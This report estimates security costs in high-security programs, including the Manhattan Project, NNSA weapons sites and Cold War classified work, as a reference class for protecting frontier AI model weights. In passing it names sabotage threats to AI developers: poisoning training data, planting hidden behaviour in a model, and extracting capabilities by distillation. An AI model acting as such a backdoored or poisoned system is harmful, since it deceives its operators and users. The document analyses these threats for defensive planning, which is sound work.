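# What Security Costs: Spending and Lost Speed in High-Security Programs, and What They Suggest for Frontier AI

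## What counts as security spending, and as a share of what?

Security spending is the money an organization uses to keep others from stealing, damaging or tampering with what it holds. Almost every organization spends something on security, if only for door locks. A few spend far more because they may face intruders who work for a foreign government or have comparable means. Nuclear weapons laboratories, nuclear power plants, defense contractors and large banks have paid for heavy protection for decades, and their budgets, audits and complaints provide a record of it.

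Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now face the same kind of intruder. The main target is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that encode what the model can do. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organization RAND, defines five levels of security for AI companies. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND judged at the time that no company could yet reach it. More recently, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third level, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not verify the report.

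No cost figure for SL5 is public. RAND interviewed about thirty people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and their estimates of how costly and how necessary the strictest measures would be varied widely. That leaves the records of programs that have already paid for serious protection. Forecasters call these programs a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to provide a starting estimate for it.

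### What theft and sabotage mean when a state does them

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force that includes engineers from the AI companies. It describes an adversary comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a state's infrastructure and a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an adversary could use methods other than hacking. RAND lists 38 ways of getting at weights, including bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, tampering with suppliers' equipment and armed break-in.

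Theft breaches confidentiality. The attacker gets a copy, and the owner may never notice. Sabotage damages integrity or availability, the other two properties that security engineers try to preserve. A saboteur might poison a model's training data, plant a hidden behavior in the model, spoil a training run or knock out the power supply. How likely states are to do this is disputed. Some strategists forecast that great powers would attack a rival's data centers before letting it build an AI that outclasses humans across all strategic fields. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews the arguments for and against this forecast.

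The distinction between theft and sabotage affects cost because the two threats require different defenses. A physical limit on how much data can leave a building protects weights from copying but doesn't stop poisoned data from coming in. Thiergart and colleagues would apply different subsets of the government's building rules depending on whether a company is worried only about stolen weights or also about sabotage. RAND's security levels cover only theft, so even an exact cost estimate for SL5 would leave out defenses needed only against sabotage.

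A third activity, distillation, is a borderline case of both. It means collecting a model's outputs and training another model on them. American security agencies warned in September 2026 that China-based companies were copying US models this way, Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. RAND counts distillation among its 38 routes, but an attacker can do it from outside, as a customer, so the guards and background checks that dominate the historical record don't defend against it.

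### The vocabulary of secrecy

Much of the evidence on the cost of security comes from the American system of official secrets, which has its own terms. The government classifies information by marking it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much harm its disclosure would do. A clearance is an official decision, made after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see classified information. The person must also need the information for their job. Compartmentalization applies this rule more strictly by giving each worker only what their own task requires, so that one spy or careless talker can give away only part of the secret.

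A collateral program is a classified program that runs under the standard secrecy rules and whose existence the government admits. A special access program, or SAP, has stricter rules than its classification level requires. Some SAPs are unacknowledged, meaning the government does not admit they exist, and may need cover stories as well as physical security.

Proposals for AI companies borrow from this system. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes protection equivalent to that for compartmented Top Secret intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues base their construction rules on those for facilities that house such material. They propose five tiers of private vetting in place of clearances, but concede that adequate vetting may eventually need the government.

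### The cost iceberg

In 1993 the US Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed the country's intelligence agencies, set up the Joint Security Commission to find a simpler and cheaper way to protect secrets. *Redefining Security*, the commission's 1994 report, compares the cost of security to an iceberg with four facets in a discussion titled *Understanding Security Costs*.

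The visible costs of security are direct and indirect. Direct costs are charges that an accountant can put a number on, such as the wages of security staff, equipment and buildings. Indirect costs are shared charges that contractors book as overhead or as general and administrative expenses. A typical example is a guard force that covers several programs at once. The hidden costs are inefficiency and lost opportunity.

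The Commission gave everyday examples of hidden security costs. A West Coast defense firm working on a SAP regularly had to send people to a sensitive site near Boston. To hide the firm's connection to the site, the program manager made them take roundabout routes and change planes on the way. Another contractor wanted to move 170 employees onto a contract for the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. All 170 already had clearances on record in a shared database, but the agency demanded new personal histories and decided each case again. After six months it had processed 32 people, or 19 percent, and the delay for the other 138 would not appear in any accounts as a security expense.

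In practice, money that somebody books as security is a direct security cost. Hidden security costs are the time and opportunities that people lose to security rules and that nobody books as security. The Commission's indirect charges fall between the two, because part of the cost of the guard force may be booked as overhead without being labeled as security.

The Commission thought most security costs were hidden, like the underwater part of an iceberg, but this was a judgment from experience, not a measurement. It had relied on long discussions with contractors, who had reason to dwell on the rules that annoyed them. The comparison is useful for deciding where to look for hidden costs, but it is a poor guide to their size.

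The Commission's bluntest finding was that, even for the visible costs, "no one has a good handle on what security really costs." It had planned to use the intelligence agencies' budget submissions for 1995 as its main source, but some programs sent no usable figures, and the rest were incomplete and inconsistent. Contractors counted much of their security spending as overhead, had no duty to report it separately and could ignore the government's surveys. Those surveys also missed the hours that employees spent filling in clearance forms or escorting visitors. One government organization estimated that a reporting system for its own contractors alone would cost about $12 million to start and $8 million a year to run. Congress had already cut the national intelligence budget by 0.5 percent in fiscal 1993, out of frustration that the agencies could not justify their security spending against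 a changing threat.

These failures date from the early 1990s, but they also cast doubt on any older percentage, because people made different decisions about what to count as security spending.

### Three measures that people confuse

A hypothetical research contractor has operating costs of $800 million a year and books $24 million of spending as security. That covers everything it spends on protection, so security is 3 percent of its operating costs (24 / 800).

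Some of the $24 million has nothing to do with secrets or spies. The Commission said the armed forces would fence off areas, police their flight lines and lock up ammunition even if no classified information existed, and it put the direct security costs of unclassified programs at half a percent to 1 percent of operating costs. Suppose the contractor would spend $10 million a year on ordinary protection anyway. Secrecy then adds $14 million, or 1.75 percent of operating cost. For an AI company that already pays for locks, guards and a cybersecurity team, the equivalent figure is the extra spending needed to withstand attacks by a state. Few sources report this extra cost, because few organizations know what they would spend without their secrets. The Commission endorsed a scheme for contractors that would have separated out the routine security costs a firm would bear with no federal contracts.

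Productivity loss is a different quantity, the amount by which security rules reduce output per unit of remaining budget or staff time. If the contractor's employees lose two hours of a forty-hour week to forms, escorts and locked rooms, they lose 5 percent of their time. With a payroll of $320 million, that comes to $16 million a year, two-thirds as much as the whole security bill, and it appears in the accounts as ordinary salaries.

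Extra security spending and lost productivity compound. If *s* is the extra share spent on security, *p* is the productivity loss, and output is proportional to the money and time left for the work, then output falls to (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*) of what it would have been. For the contractor, that is 0.9825 × 0.95, or about 93 percent, so output drops by nearly 7 percent even though the visible extra spending is under 2 percent. Proportionality is a simplification, and the 5 percent productivity loss counts only lost hours. It leaves out, for example, the effect of a conversation that two researchers never had because neither could learn what the other was doing.

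### The same bill, four percentages

The percentage also depends on the denominator. If the contractor has revenue of $1 billion and an IT budget of $80 million, the same security spending is 12.5 times as large a share of the IT budget as it is of revenue.

| Denominator | Amount a year | The $24 million bill as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000 million | 2.4% |
| Operating cost | $800 million | 3% |
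| Payroll | $320 million | 7.5% |
| IT budget | $80 million | 30% |

The contractor is equally safe in every row. The 30 percent and the 3 percent both describe its spending, but a reader who took them for two different firms' figures could wrongly conclude that one firm took security ten times as seriously as the other.

The last row can also mislead, because guards and fences are not IT, and a firm that reports security as a share of its IT budget usually counts only cybersecurity. If the contractor spent $8 million of its security budget on cybersecurity, its published figure would be 10 percent and would leave out the other $16 million. The numerator of a share therefore needs to be defined as carefully as the denominator.

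The choice of denominator matters more for AI projects because they spend so much of their money on machines. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of whether countries can build their own frontier AI, estimates that accelerators, the specialized chips used to train models, make up roughly half to two-thirds of development cost. If the invented contractor took on $800 million a year of computing, its operating cost would double, and its $24 million in security spending would fall from 3 percent of that cost to 1.5 percent, even though its security had not changed. If security spending follows headcount, a share taken from a program that spends mostly on staff will overstate the cost of protecting an AI project.

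Some of the spending would grow with the data center, though. Thiergart and colleagues want shielded racks for the machines that handle the most sensitive models, and chips that can keep their contents secret even from the computers that host them. It makes sense to scale each historical spending figure according to whether the money went mainly to watching people or to hardening equipment.

### What makes a past program a fair comparison

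Comparisons should first match programs by the adversary they planned for, because protection against an intelligence service costs more than protection against ordinary criminals. The classified programs look like the best guide, since for decades their planners assumed what the Commission called an "all-knowing, highly competent enemy". But the Commission thought this had led to locked containers inside locked strong rooms inside guarded buildings, which it considered overkill even at the height of the Cold War. Some of the historical cost is therefore waste that a new project might avoid. Heavy spending also did not always work. RAND names several American intelligence agencies among the organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, so their budgets don't show how much it would have cost to prevent them.

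The assets being compared should also be similar. Warheads are physical objects that their custodians can count. Model weights are files, but a frontier model's are large enough (terabytes) that a company can keep them in a few places and limit how fast data leaves. The research ideas behind a model are harder to contain. A later RAND report describes these "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that drive AI progress, as scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Protecting them looks more like protecting a weapon's design than guarding its plutonium, and it falls more heavily on researchers. Commercial models also stay connected to the internet to serve customers, and in 2024 RAND did not think that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

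Delay harms some organizations more than others. A plant that makes the same product every year can plan around slow procedures, but a laboratory racing a rival cannot. The SL5 draft treats the need to keep innovating quickly as a design constraint. Its goal is for companies to be able to switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to, which means starting work on buildings and chips years earlier. A useful precedent would be a program that had to make discoveries under time pressure while keeping them secret.

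Finally, security shares are comparable only if they count the same items, divide by the same total, and have the same party paying. If a government vets an AI company's staff or shares intelligence about attackers, the company's books will show a smaller security share than those of a weapons program that pays for the same work out of its own budget. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that frontier AI systems, unlike traditional defense assets, belong mostly to private companies, and they argue for public investment in security measures that no single company could justify commercially. Several of them work for a firm that sells AI security services and would gain from such spending, as they disclose.

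## What did secrecy and guarding cost the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is a close precedent for an AI project because its scientists worked in secret and believed they were racing a hostile state. The Army took over the work from civilian research agencies in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily, from the common form. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, turned uranium into plutonium, the other bomb material. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons, and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago did much of the reactor research. By the usual figures, the project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars.

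In a secret December 1945 report, the Army concluded that the project had been "more drastically guarded than any other highly secret war development", according to The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014). There is little on record about what the guards and investigators cost, and much more about how secrecy affected the research, though most of that is argument.

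### How the Army kept the secret

Secrecy in atomic research began before the Army became involved. In 1939 refugee physicists asked their American colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission, and in 1940 a committee of scientists persuaded most of them to do so, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the official account of the security system. That June the government's uranium research came under rules requiring clearances for all employees and strict compartmentalization.

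Groves's organization, the Manhattan District, extended compartmentalization from research to nearly everything else. Its staff divided up plant blueprints so that nobody saw much of the whole. They told equipment makers to manufacture an item in one place and assemble it in another, and had plant managers split raw material orders among several suppliers. Workers at one Oak Ridge plant got a plausible but false explanation of the process they were running. All of this presumably added a hidden security cost to ordinary purchasing and construction.

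The Department of Energy's *Military Police* describes two fences at Los Alamos. The outer one enclosed the whole community, and the inner one, nine and a half feet high with an alarm and 159 floodlights, enclosed the laboratories. The military police had no clearances, and once the inner fence was complete, they could go inside it only to escort visitors who also had none. The Army sent 134 horses for the sentries on horseback it expected to need, but mounted patrols proved impractical and ended in January 1944.

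Censors read the mail at Los Alamos from late 1943, and District staff searched some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for revealing articles. In June 1943 the government's Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or certain other materials. Counterintelligence agents worked undercover in project offices and plants, and elsewhere posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers. Others served as bodyguards to the leading scientists.

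Background checks covered everybody, but Groves could overrule them. In the summer of 1943 an Army investigator reported that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, might still have ties to the Communist Party. Groves ordered him cleared anyway because he thought Oppenheimer was essential. He later recalled that "speed of accomplishment was paramount" in all decisions on security, including clearances. The project therefore accepted some security risks when a precaution threatened to slow work on the bomb.

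### Counting the guards

Neither the National Counterintelligence Center nor the Department of Energy gives a dollar figure for security in these accounts. The obvious place to look for one is the intelligence and security volume of the *Manhattan District History*, the project's own 36-volume record, which the department has put online. The readily available evidence is an incomplete count of people.

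The military police at Los Alamos peaked at 486 soldiers and 9 officers. Oak Ridge and Hanford each got one company, usually 62 to 190 soldiers, in July 1944. The counterintelligence detachment started in December 1943 with an authorized strength of 25 officers and 137 enlisted agents, according to DVIDS's *CIC Detachment Activates for Manhattan Project (18 DEC 1943)*. By January 1945 it had 148 officers and 161 enlisted agents in 11 branch offices, including some technical specialists from outside the counterintelligence corps, according to the U.S. Army's *CIC Detachment Organized for Manhattan Project, December 18, 1943*.

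| Group | People | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Military police, Los Alamos | 495 | Wartime peak |
| Military police, Oak Ridge and Hanford | 124 to 380 | From July 1944 |
| Counterintelligence detachment | 309 | January 1945 |
| Total | 928 to 1,184 | |
| Total as a share of 130,000 workers | 0.7% to 0.9% | |

This share is a minimum because it leaves out the civilian guards, whose numbers these accounts don't give, the security staff of thousands of contractors, and the FBI agents who worked on project cases. Every 1,300 people missing from the table would add one percentage point. A range of 1 to 5 percent of the workforce would allow for between a few hundred and more than 5,000 uncounted people, but the 5 percent figure is a guess.

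Security probably took a smaller share of the Manhattan Project's money than of its people, because so much of the budget went to construction and equipment. If each security worker cost $3,000 a year in pay and upkeep, and the whole force served for three years, 1,300 people would have cost about $12 million and 6,500 people about $59 million, or 0.6 to 2.9 percent of the project's $2 billion. Three years is a high assumption, since the detachment existed for less than two years of the war, but the estimate leaves out fences, alarms and investigations by other agencies. Some of the guards would also have been there without any secret to protect.

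The investigators' workload depended on how many people passed through the project, which was far more than 130,000. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb at some point. The detachment handled more than 1,000 investigations of suspected subversion, over 1,500 of leaks, about 200 of suspected sabotage and about 100 of suspected espionage, according to official figures quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 agents investigated several Southern clergymen who had preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

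### Why the remote sites are not simply a security cost

Isolation was expensive because the Army and its contractors had to build roads, railroads and housing, and find labor where it was scarce. If all of that counted as security, the percentages above would be much too low.

But the Army had other reasons to build where it did. It chose the Hanford site when it expected to cool the reactors there with helium, which would have taken a great deal of electricity, and the region had plenty. It then built water-cooled reactors, which needed much less. Engineers also spaced the reactors about ten miles apart because of the danger of an accident. Those distances, which would have made sense even without secrecy, help explain Hanford's 180 miles of road and 160 miles of railroad.

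Los Alamos is a better candidate for a site isolated for secrecy. The Department of Energy attributes its status as a military post to the weapons work and the need for absolute security, and its isolation made it easier to keep out of the press. But the laboratory also needed empty land because it worked with explosives. The records don't divide the cost of isolation among secrecy, safety and electric power, so any percentage assigned to each would depend on how the author chose to divide it.

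### Szilard's list of delays

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at the Chicago laboratory, made the fullest contemporary complaint about secrecy. He objected to keeping scientists on the same project from talking to one another, not to secrecy itself. He had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, and in his *Reminiscences* (1968) he recalled assigning his patent on it to the British Admiralty because that was the only way to keep it from becoming public.

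On February 28, 1944, Leo Szilard wrote notes for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organizer of wartime science. His main charge in the notes, *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), was that officials had barred the uranium groups from exchanging information freely from the fall of 1940. At Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi were studying fission, while Harold Urey was studying how to separate uranium-235. Each side had part of what was needed to see that a small amount of separated uranium-235 would make a bomb. Szilard wrote that they failed to see this because they no longer had adequate contact, and that the American government learned of it only in the middle of 1941, from the British, whose physicists had been free to discuss both subjects.

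Szilard described other losses from secrecy. He said he could have introduced a better way of making uranium metal in 1941 if anyone had told him that Urey's project had the necessary compound. By the time he found out, in mid-1942, the government was paying for equipment that the new method would have made unnecessary. In January 1942 officials told him to stop talking to the physicist Edward Teller, who had no clearance. Szilard blamed that ban for a six-month delay in realizing how pure plutonium had to be. He also wrote that Westinghouse engineers developing the centrifuge, a machine that separates uranium isotopes by spinning, could not explain its importance to the colleagues whose support they needed.

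He thought the largest loss was one nobody could measure. He considered the Oak Ridge plants' methods clumsy, and believed some of the project's physicists would probably have invented faster and cheaper ones if they had known enough to try.

In the memorandum, Szilard complained at least as bitterly about managers who overruled scientists or never consulted them as he did about secrecy. The table sorts his main examples by the cause he gave.

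| Loss | Cause, according to Szilard | Delay he gave |
|---|---|---|
| Americans missed the small uranium-235 bomb | Secrecy: no free exchange between groups | None stated; the British told them in mid-1941 |
| Late adoption of a better way to make uranium metal | Secrecy: nobody told him of Urey's supplies | None stated; 1941 to mid-1942 by his dates |
| Late recognition that plutonium must be very pure | Secrecy: ban on talking to Teller | Six months |
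| Army hired Stone and Webster, an engineering firm unsuited to the job | Management | Four months |
| Officials moved an experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee | Management | Five months |
| Officials would not support a reactor cooled by liquid bismuth | Management | None stated |

The months lost can't simply be added up, because the project pursued several routes to a bomb in parallel and a delay on one did not necessarily delay the bomb. A month lost on plutonium chemistry in 1942 might not have delayed the bomb if the reactors to produce plutonium were not ready.

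The two causes, secrecy and bad management, also overlap. Szilard wanted a permanent board of scientists to advise on big decisions, but he pointed out that no such board could work across the different projects while compartmentalization lasted. On that view, secrecy was partly to blame for the bad management, since it kept people who knew a decision was wrong from discussing it with each other and formally objecting. As a small example, he said that in 1941 he and Fermi sat on a subcommittee that officials consulted about the bomb, but the officials asked them only narrow questions and never showed them the text of their own recommendation.

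Heavy water, a possible material for a second type of reactor, is another mixed case. Urey's group believed it had a process that would use a third or a quarter as much coal as the one the chemical company du Pont had chosen, but officials would not let the group discuss it with another firm. The justification was partly that secrecy required keeping other companies out of the field, though Szilard suspected du Pont of protecting its own position.

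### How good a witness was Szilard?

Szilard had a grievance, because officials had dissolved a committee he belonged to in June 1940 on the ground that some members were not "American citizens of long standing", and later contracts specifically barred him and Fermi from knowing about the centrifuge. He had also been promoting the bismuth-cooled reactor since February 1940 without official support. He also meant his notes to persuade Bush to change the system, so he had little reason to look for cases where compartmentalization had done no harm.

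His forecasts were too gloomy. He doubted that K-25, the Oak Ridge plant that separated uranium by pushing it as a gas through barriers, had more than an even chance of success, and he gave the Hanford reactors hardly better odds of running for a reasonable time. Both worked. That is weak evidence against his judgment, since two independent events with even odds both happen one time in four, but it does suggest that he overestimated the damage that bad decisions had done.

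Szilard was more seriously wrong about spies. He argued that withholding information from the leading scientists gained nothing, because no scientist had ever betrayed a government he worked for in wartime. By early 1944, a Soviet agent had made contacts among the employees of Szilard's own laboratory.

He holds up better on other points. Engineers later made the centrifuge the standard way of enriching uranium, although that doesn't prove that anyone could have built enough good ones by 1945. He was also candid about the events behind his most important claim. In 1939 he and a colleague had made measurements that bore on how readily uranium-235 splits, but he wrote that he was too discouraged to write them up after officials stopped his discussions with Urey. He thought the two groups would have done the simple calculation if Urey had known the result and if they had expected the government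 to pay for separating uranium. By his own account, then, the ban, his discouragement and the lack of money all contributed to the missed bomb.

The loss of morale may be the most useful item in the memorandum, because a count of lost hours would miss it. Szilard wrote that one could almost plot the morale of the Chicago scientists by counting the lights on after dinner in Eckhart Hall, where they had their offices. "At present the lights are out," he added. He attributed this to the whole way officials treated scientists, so secrecy explains only part of it.

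### The claim of eighteen months

Critics of compartmentalization sometimes say that it delayed the bomb by a year and a half, a figure Szilard gave after the war. The National Counterintelligence Center quotes him telling a congressional committee that compartmentalization had kept the Americans from realizing that they might produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said.

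The eighteen-month figure is one participant's guess and can't serve as an estimate of lost speed. It does not appear in the 1944 memorandum, and the dates there don't support it. By those dates, the ban on exchange began in the fall of 1940 and the British supplied the missing idea in the middle of 1941, less than a year later. Counting from June 1940, when the uranium work first came under the compartmentalization rules, gives about twelve months. It is also unclear whether he meant a delay to the idea or to the finished bomb. If he meant the idea, the delay was shorter than he said. If he meant the bomb, he was also assuming that an earlier idea would have brought forward the money, the factories and the engineering by at least as much.

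### Groves's case, and the exception at Los Alamos

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and claimed that it also "greatly improved overall efficiency by making our people stick to their knitting". If he was right, it sped up the project as well as improving secrecy.

Groves's argument has some merit. Scientists do wander off into interesting problems, and a wartime project with a fixed product has less room for that than a university does. But Groves was defending his own policy, and he offered no measurement. There is no record of the hours he saved by suppressing curiosity, just as there is none of Szilard's missing inventions.

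The most credible critics had less of a quarrel with the Army than Szilard did. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, suggested in December 1942 that more responsible people should be free of compartmentalization, because he worried that scientists were exchanging too little information to solve problems on time. Richard Tolman, Groves's own scientific adviser, thought in June 1943 that the proposed rules for exchange between Chicago and Los Alamos might prove too strict. The rules let only named individuals communicate, limited them to information that would help both laboratories, and barred any exchange about production reactors, weapons or schedules. James Franck, who had resigned as head of chemistry at Chicago, conceded after the war that the Army officers had to be unrelenting, but said that this had wasted talent and lost time.

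At Los Alamos, by contrast, Oppenheimer held a regular colloquium where the scientific staff heard about problems from across the laboratory. Groves disliked the practice but tolerated it. The laboratory isolated the whole community with fences, mail censorship and tight rules on outside contact, but let its scientists talk more freely with each other.

Los Alamos was only a partial exception to compartmentalization. The physicist Edward Condon left after a month, complaining that the security policy was like doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". The laboratory's success also doesn't prove that openness was faster, since Oak Ridge and Hanford succeeded under stricter rules. But their work was mostly engineering and production, where a worker can more easily do a good job without knowing what it is for. The comparison suggests that compartmentalization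 does the most harm where people are still working out what the problem is, though two or three sites in one war are too few to establish that.

### What the spies obtained

The Army guarded the project against Germany and Japan but found no evidence during the war that either had spied on it. It also never established a single case of sabotage by enemy agents. Investigators looked into every unexplained breakdown and usually found causes such as dirt in the cooling oil of a magnet or nails that somebody, probably a disgruntled worker, had driven into power cables. The only enemy action known to have interrupted production happened on March 10, 1945, when a Japanese balloon bomb drifted by chance into a power line and briefly shut down the Hanford reactors. Close surveillance may have deterred saboteurs, or there may not have been any.

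The Soviet Union, an ally, did much better at spying. Communists employed at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, were passing information to the Soviet consulate by early 1943. After the Army broke up that group, another Berkeley scientist told Soviet officials about reactors, chemical data and the arrival of British scientists. In Chicago, a Soviet agent had collected considerable technical information by the time the FBI learned of him in April 1944.

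The worst losses of secrets were at Los Alamos in late 1944 and 1945, and the project's agents learned of them only after the war. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, helped pass on classified data. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had come with the British team, gave the Soviets a substantial part of the technical knowledge of the bomb.

The laboratory's relative openness probably let Fuchs learn more than he needed to, but he was working on the weapon itself, so even a strict application of Groves's rule would have given him valuable secrets. Compartmentalization may have limited what the spies at Berkeley and Chicago could tell Moscow, but it could do much less about a trusted scientist helping to design the bomb.

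## How much do nuclear weapons sites and power stations spend on protection?

The Army built Los Alamos and the Y-12 uranium plant at Oak Ridge for the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos still designs warheads, and Y-12 still processes enriched uranium for them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Department of Energy, oversees both, along with six other main sites. Its annual budget request to Congress has a separate line for security, which covers guards, fences, badges and the counting of bomb material. Companies that run power reactors also employ armed guards to meet a federal standard, but they don't have to publish what the guards cost.

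### From a threat to a payroll

Security planning at weapons sites and reactors starts from a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. It covers the number of attackers, their weapons, explosives and training, and whether an employee would help them. The numbers are secret. For power reactors, the government publishes an outline that describes a well-trained team with automatic weapons, possibly a vehicle bomb, a cyberattack and help from an insider.

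Planners then rank the site's nuclear material by quantity and by how much work a thief would need to turn it into a bomb, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management and Cost of the Department of Energy's Protective Forces* (1994). An assembled weapon ranks highest, followed by components and metal, and then by oxides and similar compounds. Staff next assess the site's weak points and run performance tests on its existing protection. If the remaining risk is too high, they have to improve the protection.

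Security engineers commonly write that risk as

risk = *A* × (1 − *I* × *N*) × *C*

where *A* is the probability of an attack, *I* is the probability that guards detect the attackers and reach them in time, *N* is the probability that the guards then win, and *C* is the harm if they don't. If *I* and *N* are both 90 percent, the site stops only 81 percent of attacks. To stop 90 percent, it has to raise both to about 95 percent. Better guards can't make up for an alarm that nobody answers, because *I* multiplies everything the guards can do.

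*I* depends on timing. If attackers need six minutes after crossing the outer fence to break into a vault, and guards need eight to get there, the guards will be late however well armed they are. The planner can add heavier doors, put sensors farther out or station guards closer to the vault. Doors and sensors need upkeep but cost money mainly at installation, while a guard post costs money every hour of the year.

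The number of guards a site needs hardly depends on its output. The attacking team in the design basis threat is the same size whether a plant makes ten weapon parts a year or a hundred. A post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working forty hours each, before holidays, sickness and training. Ten such posts need at least 42 people, even if production halves.

A site saves money by removing the dangerous material or by shrinking the area it has to defend. Lawrence Livermore, a weapons design laboratory in California, shipped out the last of its large stocks of bomb-usable material in 2012. Y-12 got $54 million in fiscal 2025 for a project to reduce its protected area.

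### Security in the weapons budget

In fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, Congress gave NNSA $20.378 billion for Weapons Activities, the account that pays for designing, building and maintaining warheads. Defense Nuclear Security, the program that protects the sites, received $1.245 billion, or 6.1 percent, of that money, according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. A separate budget law in 2025 added $3.885 billion for weapons work and nothing for this program. NNSA expected to commit most of the added money during fiscal 2026, and including all of it lowers the security share to 5.1 percent.

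| Defense Nuclear Security, fiscal 2026 | $ million | Share of program |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, with their training, weapons and vehicles | 666.0 | 53% |
| Sensors, barriers, access control and anti-drone systems | 235.4 | 19% |
| Planning, risk assessment and testing | 123.4 | 10% |
| Protection of classified information | 80.0 | 6% |
| Clearance administration, badges and visits | 76.8 | 6% |
| Measuring and tracking nuclear material | 63.8 | 5% |
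| Total | 1,245.4 | |

More than three-quarters of the money goes to guards, physical systems and accounting for nuclear material. The two budget lines closest to what an AI laboratory would need to protect its research ideas, protecting information and administering clearances, come to $157 million, or 0.8 percent of Weapons Activities. No line includes the hours that scientists lose to the rules, so a shutdown such as the one at Los Alamos in 2004 doesn't show up here as a security cost.

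Two other programs are partly about security. Secure transport, which moves weapons and bomb material around the country in convoys with armed federal agents, received $448.8 million in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Information technology and cybersecurity received $688.0 million. Adding both in full brings the total to $2,382 million, or 11.7 percent of Weapons Activities.

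That is an upper bound, and probably well above the true figure. NNSA would need some of its trucks and aircraft even if nobody wanted to steal warheads, because it has to move them between plants. Of the information technology money, $356.6 million is for cybersecurity, and $331.4 million pays for networks, software and computing services that any organization with 60,000 workers would need. Defense Nuclear Security and cybersecurity together come to $1,602 million, or 7.9 percent, which is a more reasonable central figure for a program that doesn't ship warheads. The ordinary computing budget also includes some cost of secrecy, since NNSA runs separate classified and unclassified networks, but the agency doesn't say how much it would save by running only one.

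NNSA also funds some defenses against sabotage separately from its security program. Its Nuclear Enterprise Assurance work tries to prevent and detect subversion of the weapons and of the tools and facilities that make them. The amounts for individual sites add up to about $117 million in fiscal 2026, or 0.6 percent of the Weapons Activities budget. That is much less than NNSA spends on guards, but the work may be the closest match in the budget to checking an AI developer's chips, software and training data for tampering.

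Some security spending goes into buildings. NNSA plans an $89.9 million office building at Los Alamos with 323 workstations, at least 80 percent of them for classified work, or about $278,000 per workstation. Construction at this remote site is also expensive for reasons unrelated to secrecy, so only part of the price reflects secrecy, and NNSA doesn't report that part separately. Other government customers also pay toward security at the laboratories, an estimated $51 million in fiscal 2026 on top of the $1,245 million.

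For fiscal 2027, NNSA requested $1,306 million for Defense Nuclear Security out of $27,441 million for Weapons Activities, or 4.8 percent. The request would raise weapons spending by 35 percent and security spending by 5 percent. Congress had not enacted these figures by July 14, 2026, when the Congressional Research Service last updated its account. The armed services committees in both chambers had approved bills close to NNSA's overall request, but those bills authorize spending without providing the money. The House Appropriations Committee had approved $27.07 billion for all of NNSA, 17 percent less than requested, and its Senate counterpart had not yet produced a bill. If Congress cuts the weapons budget but keeps the security budget the same, security's share will go back up.

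### Do sites with bomb material pay more?

The table below compares sites using the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026). The total is everything the department budgeted for the site in fiscal 2026, including construction and environmental cleanup. Security is the site's physical security line, which excludes cybersecurity. The shares are this report's own calculations.

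| Site | Main work | Security, $ million | Total, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada National Security Site | Underground experiments with plutonium | 141.9 | 849.1 | 16.7% |
| Pantex, Texas | Assembling and dismantling warheads | 180.2 | 1,182.3 | 15.2% |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Reactor research | 158.6 | 1,686.6 | 9.4% |
| Y-12, Tennessee | Enriched uranium parts | 219.4 | 2,423.5 | 9.1% |
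| Lawrence Livermore | Weapons research | 100.6 | 2,646.5 | 3.8% |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Tritium and plutonium | 131.1 | 3,429.7 | 3.8% |
| Los Alamos | Weapons research, plutonium parts | 156.3 | 5,125.3 | 3.1% |
| Sandia | Weapons engineering | 95.2 | 3,205.3 | 3.0% |
| Kansas City | Non-nuclear parts | 39.8 | 1,589.6 | 2.5% |
| Lawrence Berkeley | Open scientific research | 8.0 | 1,034.0 | 0.8% |

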